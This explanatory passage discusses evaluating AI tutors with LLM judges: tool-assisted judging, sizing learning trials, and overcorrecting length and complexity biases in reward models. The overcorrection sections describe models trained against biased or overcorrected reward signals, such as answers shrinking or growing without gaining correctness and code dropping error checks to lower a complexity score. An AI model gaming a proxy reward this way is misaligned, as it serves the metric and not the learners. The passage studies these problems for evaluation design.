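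Tools can take over some of the checking. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a judge that first decides which tools would help, then searches the web or runs code, and finally uses the results to choose an answer. The tools helped most with difficult programming problems and had mixed results in mathematics. On long factual answers, they raised a simple GPT-4o judge's accuracy from 63% to 81%, but a more detailed prompt without tools reached 78%. Tools also add cost, and they help with correctness but not with needless complexity. The same limitation applies to proof checkers and to the website where Zhuo and colleagues let voters run code.

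### Testing learners later

The most direct measure is whether students can solve new problems without the tutor. The team would randomly give some students the simple explanation and others the elaborate one, then test both groups a week later. It could also check whether the explanations the judge prefers teach more. No trial has done this for jargon in an AI tutor's answers, though Mayer and Jackson's experiment with formulas in explanations of ocean waves came close.

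Such trials need many students. If elaboration lowers scores by a third of a standard deviation, as the 2020 estimate for seductive details suggests, a team needs about 145 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it lowers them by only 0.16 standard deviations, as the 2026 estimate suggests, the team needs about 610 in each group. Most teams couldn't run a trial that large for every change to a tutor. They could run one to test whether a judge's choices predict learning and, if so, use the judge for everyday decisions.

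### Overcorrection

Correcting a preference for long answers can go too far. The newer reward models that penalized wordy solutions in Fein and colleagues' tests had been trained on data curated to remove that preference. A tutor trained on these models' scores might leave out steps that beginners need.

A strong length correction can reverse the change in answer length rather than remove it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a model on mathematics using another model's scores as the reward, with four strengths of length correction. The uncorrected scores favored short answers, and training on them made the model's answers 35% shorter. Training with the full correction made them 34% longer. Neither change meant the answers were more correct.

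Ji and colleagues saw a different kind of overcorrection when they had a large language model write the warnings about style. One judge then scored the plain strong idea above the dressed-up weak one every time, up from 90% of the time. But when style wasn't misleading, its success rate at recognizing differences in substance fell from 80% to 50%. Style alone also changed its scores twice as much as before. A team that tested the judge only on elaborate wrong answers would have missed both problems.

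Similar damage could occur in code. Checking for an empty file or a failed connection adds branches, so a model trained to minimize cyclomatic complexity might learn to omit these checks. APPS tests would rarely reveal the omission because the problems specify their input. In mathematics, a judge that penalizes length might prefer a proof that skips a necessary case, and one that penalizes jargon might mark down technical terms that a student has to learn.

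To catch this, the team can add questions on which experts agree that the complexity is necessary. Each has an adequate answer and a simpler one that leaves out something the learner needs, such as error handling, a case in a proof or a technical term from the syllabus. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a correction cuts the judge's preference for needless elaboration from 62% to 30%, but on 100 questions where the complexity is necessary, the judge now chooses the adequate answer 76 times instead of 90. It has partly learned to prefer whatever is simpler. A weaker correction may do better. When Fein and colleagues removed a reward model's preference for confident statements, the correlation between the confidence it favored and correctness fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at full strength, but stayed at 0.35 at half strength.
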